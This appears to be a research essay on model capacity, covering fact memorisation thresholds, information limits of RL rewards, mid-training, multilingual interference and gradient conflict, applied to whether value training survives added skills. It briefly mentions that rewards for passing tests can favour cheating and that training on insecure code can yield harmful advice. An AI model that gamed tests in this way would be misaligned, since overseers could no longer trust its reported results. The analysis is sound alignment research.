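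In a 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies, accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' share of training rose from 10% to 25%. It climbed steadily once the share passed 30%. In a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. Models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. When the share was fixed and model size increased instead, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size, then rose quickly to above 60%.

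Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long at a 20% share, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had needed only 1,000 exposures to reach full capacity when they had nothing else to learn. At somewhat higher shares, longer training worked, but the time required rose at least exponentially as the share fell.

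The model also had enough capacity for the biographies. If the attributes had about as many possible values as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the biographies of 320,000 people contain about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model could hold 140 million bits, so the facts would have taken up about a tenth of its capacity. The model used nearly all of its capacity for web text instead.

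### Where the threshold comes from

Gu and colleagues explain the jump with the same kind of marginal reasoning that applies to dimensions. They imagine a perfectly trained model that can store $M$ bits and divides them to minimize its total error. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the training data and $p$ the frequency of a given fact within the biographies.

Storing one more bit about the people lowers the model's error on the biographies by $p$. Since the biographies make up a share $r$ of the data, the model's total error falls by $rp$. This gain stays the same until the model knows every fact, because all the facts are equally common.

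Web text behaves differently. Experience with language models suggests that the error on it falls as a power of the model's size:

$$F(M) = C + A\,M^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Differentiating this gives the gain from one more bit about web text, which counts for a share $1-r$ of the total:

$$(1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

This gain shrinks as $M$ grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns first and has only less useful ones left. A small model still has valuable things to learn from the web, so it spends nothing on the biographies. They become worth storing when

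$$rp > (1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Solving for $M$ gives the critical size:

$$M_{\text{thres}} = \left(\frac{(1-r)\,A\,\alpha}{r\,p}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+1}}$$

Beyond that size, every extra bit goes to the biographies until the model has stored all of them, since web text now offers less per bit. That is why accuracy jumps. One can also turn the formula round to ask how common a fact has to be before a model of a given size will learn it. A fact's overall frequency is $f = rp$, and when $r$ is small,

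$$f_{\text{thres}} \approx A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The threshold falls faster than the model grows. Gu and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at about 0.283 for their web text, which makes the exponent 1.283. A model twice as large should therefore learn facts 2.4 times rarer, and one ten times as large should learn facts 19 times rarer.

To check this, they made some biographies much more common than others and recorded, for each size of model, how common a biography had to be before the model learned it. The exponent was 1.152, a little below the prediction but still above one. Similarly, in three families of published models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects from Wikipedia's database, although the rate of improvement varied between families.

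Another experiment supports the idea that the frequency of each fact is what counts. If the biographies keep their share of training but cover fewer people, each person comes up more often. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people, but reached 37% accuracy when Gu and colleagues removed half of them. When they kept 62.5% of the people, accuracy was near zero.

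An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li fits this account less well. When they trained on seven parts junk text to one part useful facts, a model that had seen each fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it would have without the junk. Putting a special marker, much like a website's name, in front of the useful text reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. A marker doesn't add capacity, so most of the loss must have come from training that failed to pick out what was worth storing, rather than from a lack of room. More exposures also helped, and at 1,000 the loss was only 1.3-fold. By contrast, Gu and colleagues' model gained nothing from 3,000 exposures, perhaps because web text contains so much more that is worth learning than junk does. Even so, some of what looks like a capacity threshold in their results might be a difficulty in training.

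### From facts to values

Suppose the finer points of a model's values behave like these biographies. Passages about when it is kind to withhold a diagnosis are already rare. If a developer doubles the amount of training data by adding code and mathematics, their share of the total halves. By the formula above, the model would then need to be about 1.7 times larger to learn the same distinctions, assuming the new data competes for space much as web text does. A model that stayed the same size would lose the rarest distinctions altogether but keep the common ones, such as refusing to help build bombs.

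Such a loss would be easy to mistake for dilution, because restoring the passage's share of the training data would bring the distinction back. But a larger model would have kept the distinction at the lower share, so the model really was short of capacity. An experimenter who restores the share of value data therefore still needs to vary the size of the model. Small test models could also be misleading, because they might lose distinctions that the full-sized model would keep.

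No one has shown that values behave like this. A model can only learn the facts in the biographies one at a time, and the derivation assumes they share no information with the web text. Moral distinctions overlap heavily with ordinary writing. What a model learns from novels about shame or loyalty can help it with a case it has rarely seen, so a fine distinction might need very little extra space. Basareh and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. A well-tuned network could memorise the same number of facts with a smaller width when some of the facts followed from others, as "B is A's sibling" follows from "A is B's sibling".

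Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold in a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, so the effect isn't confined to arbitrary facts. They expect the threshold to be harder to see in varied real-world data, because different items would have different thresholds. A test that averaged over many moral distinctions might then show a gradual decline even if the network lost each distinction suddenly.

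Their theory also describes a single stage of training, where the model is scored on predicting text. In later stages, a reward can make a rare distinction count for far more than its frequency in web text suggests. When skill training comes after value training, what matters is whether the model keeps a distinction it has already learned. Gu and colleagues measured only whether models learned new facts, and a fact too rare for a model to learn might still survive for some time in a model that already knew it.

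## How much space new skills and values need

Developers add skills mainly by mid-training on very large collections of code and by RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. These two methods take up very different amounts of a network's capacity. For scale, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 14 billion bits.

### What a pass-or-fail reward can teach

An episode of RL is one attempt at a task. The model may write thousands of tokens, after which the checking program returns a pass or a fail. If the model passes a fraction $p$ of the time, the result carries on average

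$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit when half the attempts pass, 0.47 bits when a tenth pass, and 0.08 when one in a hundred does. Ten million episodes therefore supply at most ten million bits, which is 0.07% of what the 7-billion-parameter model can hold.

The thousands of tokens in each attempt don't raise this limit, because the model wrote them itself. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that without the reward, these attempts contain no useful signal for improving at the task.

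*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies the same argument to real training runs. One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million episodes and so received at most 5.3 million bits.

Richer feedback raises the limit. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits and a 16-bit number up to 16. Written feedback of 1,024 tokens could carry about 17,600 bits. Real prose carries far less than that because it is predictable, but even at one bit per token, ten million comments of that length would contain about 10 billion bits, or most of what the model can hold. The argument that RL needs little space therefore applies to pass-or-fail rewards and simple scores, but is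 much weaker if developers train models on written feedback.

A small amount of information can still change behaviour a great deal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among $N$ finished training runs conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so picking the best of eight conveys at most three bits. But one bit can be enough to select a perfect candidate over a poor one. Similarly, a few bits of reward might teach a model to ignore a user's feelings whenever it is debugging code. A sharp change in values during RL is therefore not evidence that the network ran out of capacity.

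RL can change many parameters even when the new skill needs little capacity. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that it had changed between 5% and 30% of their parameters. The changes were spread over nearly all the network's matrices and were close to full rank, meaning that they couldn't be written exactly as a combination of a few simple patterns. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL updates concentrate in a few directions. These findings may be compatible, since an update can have one dominant direction and many tiny components that raise its rank but have little effect. Either way, changing millions of parameters gives RL many chances to overwrite what the network has already learned.

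### Reasoning skills in a few hundred bits

Researchers can test the information argument by restricting how much of the network RL may change. The usual tool is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes each of the network's matrices $W$ and trains only a small addition:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $\gamma$ is a constant, and the rank is the number of rows in $A$. Thinking Machines found that adapters of rank 1 learned mathematics through RL as well as training the whole network did. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters, which is ample for 320,000 bits.

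Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues went much further with TinyLoRA, a method that generates the changes to all the matrices from a short list of trained numbers, using fixed random patterns and the structure of the original matrices. Training 13 such numbers (208 bits) with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Some of that gain may reflect how the test was run, because another table in the paper lists a baseline of 88.2% for the same model, taken from another source. The results on a wider set of six mathematics tests are more convincing. The average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 when RL could change all 7.6 billion parameters.

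Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse under the same restriction, reaching only 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. The researchers suggest that this is because a model trained to imitate a solution has to learn its wording and other incidental details, whereas a reward depends only on the answer.

The 208 bits probably don't contain the ability to solve word problems. The paper suggests that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mostly had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Larger models also needed fewer trained numbers, which fits this explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar size, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. So reasoning may require a lot of capacity, but the network had already committed most of it before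 RL began.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the result beyond mathematics in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They compressed what a 4-billion-parameter model learned from RL into 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge questions, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987 for writing database queries. The compressed versions kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary adapters. The largest is about a millionth of the 8 billion bits such a model could store.

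Zhu and colleagues first trained a much larger adapter, though, and then taught the small one to imitate it. Their figures show how little space the skill needs once someone has found a compact form for it. Ordinary RL doesn't reward compactness, so it may use more of the network than necessary.

### Why mid-training is different

The one-bit limit doesn't apply to mid-training, because the model learns from every token it predicts. Thinking Machines estimates that a model absorbs about a thousand times less information per token from RL than from supervised learning when episodes are thousands of tokens long. It also found that adapters fall behind full training once a supervised dataset exceeds their capacity.

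Mid-training can use hundreds of billions of tokens or more. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 500 billion tokens. About 41% came from proposed changes to software and the discussions around them, 20% from whole code repositories, and 10% from records of AI agents at work. Another 20% was pretraining data, replayed to protect what the model already knew. The paper reports that GLM-5 had about 1.55 trillion tokens of mid-training, Kimi-Dev about 150 billion, and Qwen3-Coder-Next trillions, of which 600 billion were repository data in 370 programming languages.

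Lightning has 30 billion parameters. Only about 3 billion are active for any one token, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* finds that total size predicts a model's factual knowledge better than active size does. At 2 bits per parameter, Lightning could store about 60 billion bits. If each of the 400 billion non-replay tokens contained one bit of new information, together they would contain almost seven times that amount.

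*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates the capacity available in pretraining at about 3 bits per token. This assumes that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters, each holding about 30 bits, and was trained on ten trillion tokens. In experiments, networks have stored only 2 bits per parameter, which would lower the estimate to 0.2 bits per token. At that rate, the new mid-training data would get 80 billion bits, more than Lightning has.

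Some tokens don't count towards the load. Developers often exclude tool output from the training loss, so the model reads it without learning to predict it. In the agent records used by *TrajLong* (2026), the model trained on 22.5% of the tokens in coding tasks and 9.8% of those in search tasks. Agent records therefore add much less to the load than their length suggests, but they are a small part of a mixture like NVIDIA's.

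How much a model needs to keep from all this code is much harder to estimate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* distinguishes procedural skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, from arbitrary facts. Better training methods have packed these skills into ever smaller models, but the number of facts per parameter showed no clear improvement over time across 100 models. Coding needs both skills and facts. Testing a change before submitting it is a procedure that works in any language, but the name and arguments of each function in an obscure library are facts that a model must store separately or look up.

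NVIDIA's results are consistent with this. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the score rose from 60.7 to 64.1 after 100 billion tokens but had reached only 64.5 after 500 billion. On a version covering several programming languages, it kept rising over the same range, from 55.8 to 62.8. Broader skills may keep needing more space, although more practice would also help with languages the model had rarely seen.

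In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a full network has to learn something new. They trained two small models on English text, one with 20 tokens per parameter and the other with 17,000, and then taught both Spanish while penalising any change in their predictions on English text. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, at every strength of penalty. Since the penalty should have prevented simple overwriting, this is good evidence that the model was short of capacity. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that had started from the same level of performance.

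In a further experiment on mathematics, however, the penalty protected old knowledge far more than extra size did. The models that ran short of capacity had only 6 million parameters. Marek and colleagues note that some released models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so small commercial models could also run short, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

Supervised training on a narrower skill can also weaken general abilities. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught two models of about 4 billion parameters to use tools. Planning improved up to an adapter rank of 32, but after training, one model kept about 80% of its earlier score on general multiple-choice questions and the other only 61%. There was no larger model for comparison, so the loss could easily be due to overwriting rather than a lack of capacity.

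### The case that values take little space

By the time a developer trains a model's values, the model has already learned most of the relevant concepts from human writing. Training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, and a few internal directions often control this change. As the elephant example showed, such a direction doesn't contain a description of what goodness is. But if the model has already learned one, value training may only have to connect it to the model's choices, which could take very few bits.

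Preference training supplies little information for the same reason that RL does. A person's choice of the better of two answers carries at most one bit, so a million choices carry at most a million. The answers themselves can teach the model more if another model or a person wrote them. Mukherjee and colleagues found that one round of preference training left 81% of the parameters effectively unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter model, and 95% in a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that preference training, like RL, produces updates dominated by a few directions.

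Some developers also write down the values they want a model to have in a document called a constitution. A constitution of 30,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 150,000, takes at most about 516,000 bits to store. That is less than 0.004% of what the 7-billion-parameter model can hold.

The document is short because it relies on what the network has already learned. A network can apply "Be tactful with the bereaved" because it has learned from thousands of novels and letters how grieving people react to a careless remark. If coding data displaced that knowledge, the sentence would still be easy to store, but it would no longer make the network tactful. An estimate of the space that values need therefore has to include the knowledge they draw on, although the model would probably keep much of that knowledge anyway to predict ordinary text.

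### The case that they take a lot

No short rule can determine when a joke at a funeral is welcome or how bluntly an editor should criticise a first novel. Suppose ten factors, such as harm and fairness, explained 95% of the variation in people's moral judgements. A model that had learned only those factors would do very well on average, but the remaining 5% could come almost entirely from cases like these, which require nuanced values.

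The space needed depends on how many of these distinctions a model has to store separately because it can't derive them from anything else it knows. The table compares these amounts directly, but its last three rows rely on assumed numbers.

| Load | Bits | Share of a 14-billion-bit store |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution of 30,000 tokens | at most 0.5 million | 0.004% |
| 10 million pass-or-fail episodes | at most 10 million | 0.07% |
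| 10 million episodes scored from 1 to 10 | at most 33 million | 0.2% |
| 1 million separate moral distinctions, 50 bits each | 50 million | 0.4% |
| 100 million separate moral distinctions, 100 bits each | 10 billion | 71% |
| 400 billion new mid-training tokens, 1 bit each | 400 billion | about 2,900% |

A hundred million distinctions seems far too many for one person, who would have to learn more than 3,000 a day for 80 years. A million would take about 34 a day, which is still a lot but easier to imagine. A model that serves people from many cultures and professions needs more than any individual does, though it can derive many of them from general principles. About 1% of the store, or less, seems a reasonable guess for what a model must keep specifically for its values, but this could be off by a factor of ten or more.

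Even if the guess is right, a value that needs little space could still be lost. Mid-training data could crowd out rare moral distinctions, just as web text crowded out the biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Pass-or-fail RL, by contrast, adds so little to what the network must store that a shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain why values get worse during it.

### Removing capacity as a reverse test

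An experimenter can take capacity away from a trained model instead of adding skills until something fails. Pruning removes the parameters that seem to matter least, and quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. If fine moral distinctions depend on scarce capacity, the model should lose them well before it loses blunt refusals, and at about the same point as it loses equally rare facts.

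In Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, rounding a model's weights to 8 bits caused no loss of stored facts, so a decline in moral judgement at that precision would suggest some other kind of damage. At 4 bits, by their figures, a 7-billion-parameter model would hold only about 4.9 billion bits of knowledge, as much as a full-precision model with 2.5 billion parameters. But their models stored only arbitrary facts, so the measurements don't show whether a model would lose moral judgement or fairness before or after rare knowledge.

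*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has questions at seven levels of obscurity. An experimenter could use them to find the level at which compression starts to cause errors, then compare that with the point at which the model stops telling paired moral cases apart. Refusals complicate the comparison because they can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in heavily safety-tuned models, so a compressed model that refused less could appear to have learned new facts.

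Fairness scores can also be misleading. A model too damaged to understand the question would choose at random between a stereotyped answer and an unstereotyped one, and so would look perfectly unbiased. Researchers should therefore pair moral cases with non-moral cases of similar difficulty, to see whether compression has harmed the model's values in particular or just its reading comprehension.

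Compression also differs from competition in how it selects what to remove. Rounding affects every parameter, useful or not. Pruning methods often estimate usefulness from a sample of text, so parameters that matter only for moral dilemmas will look dispensable if the sample contains none. Briefly training the compressed model on its original mixture of data would reallocate the remaining space, which is closer to what happens when a model learns new skills.

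Compressing only the value training would give a more direct estimate. Zhu and colleagues rounded each number in their small adapters to one of five levels, about 2.3 bits, with only a modest loss of skill. One could train an adapter on careful moral judgement in the same way, then shrink it until the model failed first on paired cases and then on plain refusals. Comparing the adapter's size in bits at each failure would show how much more space nuanced judgement takes than a blunt rule, given what the network has already learned.

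## What happens when languages are added to a model of fixed size

Adding languages is the best-controlled case of giving a network more to learn. Researchers have text in hundreds of languages, can add one without changing the text in the others, and can measure how well a model predicts each.

The curse of multilinguality is the fall in per-language performance when developers train a model of fixed size on more languages. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) named it in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, the paper that introduced the 100-language model XLM-R. They trained models of one size on five sets of languages, from 7 to 100, and tested how accurately each model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for languages with little text, but by 100 languages accuracy had fallen from 71.8% to 67.7%.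 When they widened the network as they added languages, a 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but a 100-language model was still less accurate.

The partial recovery fits a shortage of capacity, but adding languages also reduced each one's portion of the training and made them all share a vocabulary of fixed size. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) cites later work suggesting that the curse may simply come from splitting each language's words into tokens less well.

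### Keeping a language's data and adding others

To control for vocabulary and the amount of data, Chang and colleagues kept each target language's text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the same while mixing in text from ten other languages. They did this for 252 target languages and three model sizes, which took more than 8,400 training runs.

To make the results comparable, they also trained 1,989 models on one language each, with different amounts of text, and fitted curves relating performance to the amount of text. These curves let them estimate how much text in the target language alone would have done as well as the multilingual mixture.

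In the largest models, adding a billion tokens in other languages harmed performance in a language with a billion tokens of its own as much as removing 63% of that language's text. In the smallest models, the harm was equivalent to removing 88%. For a language with only a million tokens, the added text helped. At best, it helped as much as having 33% more text in that language in the largest models, and 12% more in the smallest.

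The drop in performance was smaller in larger models, so Chang and colleagues call limited capacity the likely cause. But their measure, which converts each drop into an equivalent amount of training text, may exaggerate the difference between models. Extra text improves a very small model much less than a larger one, so even a slight drop in the small model's performance is equivalent to losing a large share of its text. The target language's share of training also halved, so dilution could explain some of the drop.

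The models were also tiny, with at most 45.8 million parameters, and Chang and colleagues note that larger models are less likely to run out of capacity.

The smallest model had 4.6 million parameters, not counting the other languages' vocabulary. Its vocabulary table, with 32,000 entries of 128 numbers each, took up about 4.1 million of them. That left roughly half a million for everything the languages had to share.

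### A formula for the number of languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, covered a far wider range of sizes. Of their 774 training runs, 120 tested capacity, using mixtures of 4 to 50 languages and models of about 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula for the loss, or prediction error, on one language:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,K^{\phi}N^{-\alpha} + B\,K^{\psi}D_t^{-\beta}$$

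Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters, and $D_t$ the number of training tokens in the language. $L_\infty$ is the error no model could remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. The second term is the error due to limited model size, and the third is the error due to limited data.

The fitted value of $\phi$ was 0.11, so doubling the number of languages raises the size term by about 8%. This increase reflects competition between languages for the model's capacity. The value of $\psi$ was −0.04, so the same doubling lowers the data term by about 3% if the amount of data per language stays the same. This decrease reflects transfer, since training on one language helps the model learn others.

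Suppose a developer multiplies the number of languages by $r$ and wants each to do as well as before. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the total number of tokens, so making the model 1% larger costs the same as adding 1% more data. At the cheapest combination, both must reduce the error equally, which happens when $\alpha$ times the size term equals $\beta$ times the data term. The two terms must also add up to the same total as before. If the original model was already the cheapest for its level of error, only one pair of values meets both conditions, so each term has to return to its old value:

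$$A\,(rK)^{\phi}N'^{-\alpha} = A\,K^{\phi}N^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{N'}{N} = r^{\phi/\alpha}$$

The same step for the data term gives

$$\frac{D_t'}{D_t} = r^{\psi/\beta}, \qquad \frac{D_{\text{tot}}'}{D_{\text{tot}}} = r^{1+\psi/\beta}$$

where $D_{\text{tot}}$ counts the tokens in all languages. Google Research's *ATLAS* summary gives the result for a doubling, and Longpre and colleagues give it for a fourfold increase. The last row below extends the same rule.

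| Languages | Model size | Total data | Data per language | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | 83% of before | × 1.96 |
| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | 68% | × 3.8 |
| × 10 | × 1.75 | × 5.3 | 53% | × 9.3 |

If the developer doubles the number of languages but keeps the model size and the data per language the same, compute doubles. That is slightly more than the 1.96-fold increase the rule requires, so the loss should stay about the same. The extra languages take up capacity, but what the model learns from them makes up for it.

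This balance depends on how large the model is relative to its training data. The published multipliers imply that $\alpha$ is about 0.45 and $\beta$ about 0.15, which makes the size term about a quarter of the reducible error in a compute-optimal model. In a small model trained on far more data than that, the size term might be three quarters of the reducible error. Doubling the number of languages would then raise that error by about 5%, even if each language kept the same amount of data. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which performance fell for languages with plenty of text and rose for languages with little.

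The exponent of 0.11 may not measure capacity alone. Longpre and colleagues sampled all languages equally, and their 50-language mixture included Guarani and Bambara, which have little text online. Mixtures with more languages therefore contained more repeated text, which the formula does not account for, and probably more noise.

Their experiments on pairs of languages are further evidence that limited capacity causes interference. Pairs that interfered with each other in small models interfered much less in larger ones, and interference grew as a model of fixed size trained on more tokens. The effects were often one-sided, and how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return.

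### The dispute over the cause

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, argue that increasing the number of languages does little harm in itself. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion of English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 of them.

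When Foroutan and colleagues gave rarer languages a larger share of the training data, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707, even though English still had 40 billion tokens. They attribute the increase to noisy text in the rare languages. They also think English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which had less data in this version. A skill can therefore get worse because training includes less of something that helped it, even when the network has plenty of capacity.

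The stable result is weaker evidence against competition for capacity than it appears. The total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so the extra languages shared a fixed 60 billion, and the rarest received very little when languages were sampled in natural proportions. The models were also trained on only about 33 tokens per parameter, and Marek and colleagues' lightly trained model, at 20 tokens per parameter, also had room for a second language.

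In another experiment, Foroutan and colleagues increased the amount the models had to learn. They kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English until it made up 60% of a total of 225 billion. Performance in the other languages hardly fell in models of either 1.1 or 3 billion parameters. The models apparently still had spare capacity at those sizes and amounts of training.

They also varied the order of training. Starting with English, or with a few major languages, changed the course of training, and each new group of languages temporarily raised the loss on the earlier ones. By the end, the other languages had reached about the same loss regardless of the order. Overwriting therefore seems an unlikely cause of lasting harm when the old languages stay in the training mixture.

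Rahbar's slang-normalisation experiment seems to point the other way, since performance fell as languages were added even when the total data was capped. In the runs where the data grew with each added language, the English score dropped from 0.384 alone to 0.088 alongside eleven others. But the model processes one word at a time, and the vocabulary Rahbar describes has no symbol for the language. In English slang, "u" should become "you", while in Dutch "u" is already a correct word. A model given only the word can't get both right, however large it is, so conflicts like this probably caused some of the decline.

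In Rahbar's experiments, results for two languages, Spanish and Italian, improved as other languages were added. These two had the fewest examples of words that needed changing, and the model did worse on them than if it had left every word alone. Adding languages reduced the damage, much as it helped the languages with little text in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained models that read text as images, so languages don't compete for vocabulary entries. They increased the number of languages from 4 to 16 while keeping the data and compute for each language constant. At 86 million parameters, performance on the original four languages fell on all five benchmarks. A model with 307 million parameters, trained on all 16 languages, did better than every smaller model.

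This rules out less training as the cause of the decline, but it doesn't show that the decline is smaller in larger models. A larger model usually does better anyway, and Kesen and colleagues didn't train one on only four languages. If the gap between the larger model's four-language and 16-language versions were as wide as the small model's, the extra parameters would have raised performance without reducing the decline from adding languages.

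Shaham and colleagues' translation experiments still isolate the effect of capacity best, because they tested each model size with different amounts of competing data and the harm disappeared as models grew. Chang and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues also compared several model sizes, and their results agree. Together, these studies are good evidence that languages compete for capacity. The competition appears to be mild in models of a few billion parameters, unless they are trained long enough to fill their capacity.

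### How many dimensions a language needs

In August 2026, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, proved that the number of dimensions a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. They assume that all languages express the same concepts. The representation of concept $c$ in language $\ell$ can then consist of two parts:

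$$x_{c,\ell} = \frac{z_c \oplus u_\ell}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}$$

The list of numbers $z_c$ represents the concept, $u_\ell$ marks the language, $q$ is the length of the marker, and $\oplus$ joins the two lists end to end. All words in one language share a marker, so the concepts alone determine which of them are most similar. Translations share a concept, so they are closer to one another than to words with other meanings if the markers are fairly close together.

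The model still has to fit in enough distinct markers. The number of directions that can keep a minimum angle between them grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. They also prove that no arrangement can make this growth slower than logarithmic, because every concept needs a distinguishable version in each language.

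The theorem is about width, though, and a model must also store each language's words and grammar in its parameters. If each language had 20,000 words that took 50 bits each, 7,000 languages would need 7 billion bits, or half of what a 7-billion-parameter model can hold. These numbers are illustrative, but this storage grows in proportion to the number of languages. The proof also shows only that a good arrangement exists, and training might not find it.

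Experiments by Bafna and colleagues suggest that adding languages to a model of fixed size often doesn't worsen the structure of its representations. The researchers trained small networks on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups, which varied the total training, the balance between languages and the choice of languages to test. The structure got worse in four set-ups but not in the other four, which generally kept plenty of text for the languages being tested. Since all the networks were the same size, the experiments can't show how much of the decline came from limited capacity.

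### How far languages resemble values

Value data resembles a language with little text in that a model can learn much of what it needs from other material. Chang and colleagues found that such languages benefit from a moderate amount of text in other languages, especially those with similar grammar. By analogy, novels and letters might improve a model's moral judgement more than code would. Too much other material could do harm, however. For languages with ten million tokens of their own, adding a billion tokens from other languages hurt performance in all but the largest models.

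A model can also reuse knowledge across languages in a way that it may not be able to between capabilities and values. A French sentence about a dog and its German translation express the same thought, so most of what the model knows applies to both. An algebra proof and a decision about whether to tell a patient the truth have no such shared meaning. Reuse helps offset the capacity that extra languages take up, but it could help much less when the additions are mathematics and code.

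A model can usually identify a language from a few words and rarely has to use Finnish and Thai at the same time, but it has to apply its values while it uses its skills. An agent that finds a security flaw in a customer's program has to reason about code and honesty together, which is when overlapping features interfere. Rahbar's unmarked words may be a better comparison for values and skills, because the model had to apply incompatible habits when it could not identify which one was appropriate.

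A reward for passing tests can favour cheating, so training for a capability could directly worsen a model's values. Languages mostly avoid this kind of conflict, since training on Thai does not reward worse Finnish. Multilingual training also usually keeps every language in the mixture to the end, whereas a long run of training on mathematics problems may include no examples of good conduct.

Studies that add languages to a model mostly report average prediction error, which depends mainly on common words and constructions. A model could lose a few rare English idioms while its average error on English stayed the same. Stable average error is therefore weak evidence that a model would keep fine moral distinctions as it gained capabilities.

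## What happens when tasks and data types are trained together

Two languages have more in common than mathematics and casual conversation do, or than text and recorded speech do. Experiments that train one network on either of these pairs therefore resemble the case of skills and values more closely than multilingual experiments do.

### Gradient conflict in a network with two parameters

Suppose a network has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and has to learn mathematics and chat. Its errors on the two tasks are

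$$L_{\text{maths}} = 2x^2, \qquad L_{\text{chat}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y-2)^2$$

and training has reached $x=1$, $y=0$. The gradient of a task lists how quickly its error rises as each parameter increases. At this point it is $(4, 0)$ for mathematics and $(-1, 1)$ for chat, so mathematics would improve if $x$ went down and chat would improve if $x$ went up. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures how far they agree:

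$$\cos = \frac{g_{\text{maths}}\cdot g_{\text{chat}}}{\lVert g_{\text{maths}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{chat}}\rVert} = \frac{-4}{4\times 1.41} \approx -0.71$$

A cosine of 1 means the tasks' gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means they conflict.

Gradient descent adds the two gradients, which gives $(3, 1)$, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.01, $x$ falls by 0.03 and $y$ by 0.01. The error on mathematics drops by about 0.12, while the error on chat rises by 0.02.

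Yu and colleagues introduced a remedy called gradient surgery in 2020, which Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, later adapted to RL for language models. When two gradients conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g'_{\text{maths}} = g_{\text{maths}} - \frac{g_{\text{maths}}\cdot g_{\text{chat}}}{\lVert g_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{chat}} = (4,0)+2\,(-1,1) = (2,2)$$

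The same calculation changes the chat gradient to $(0, 1)$. The two gradients now sum to $(2, 3)$, and a step of the same size lowers the error on mathematics by about 0.08 and the error on chat by 0.01.

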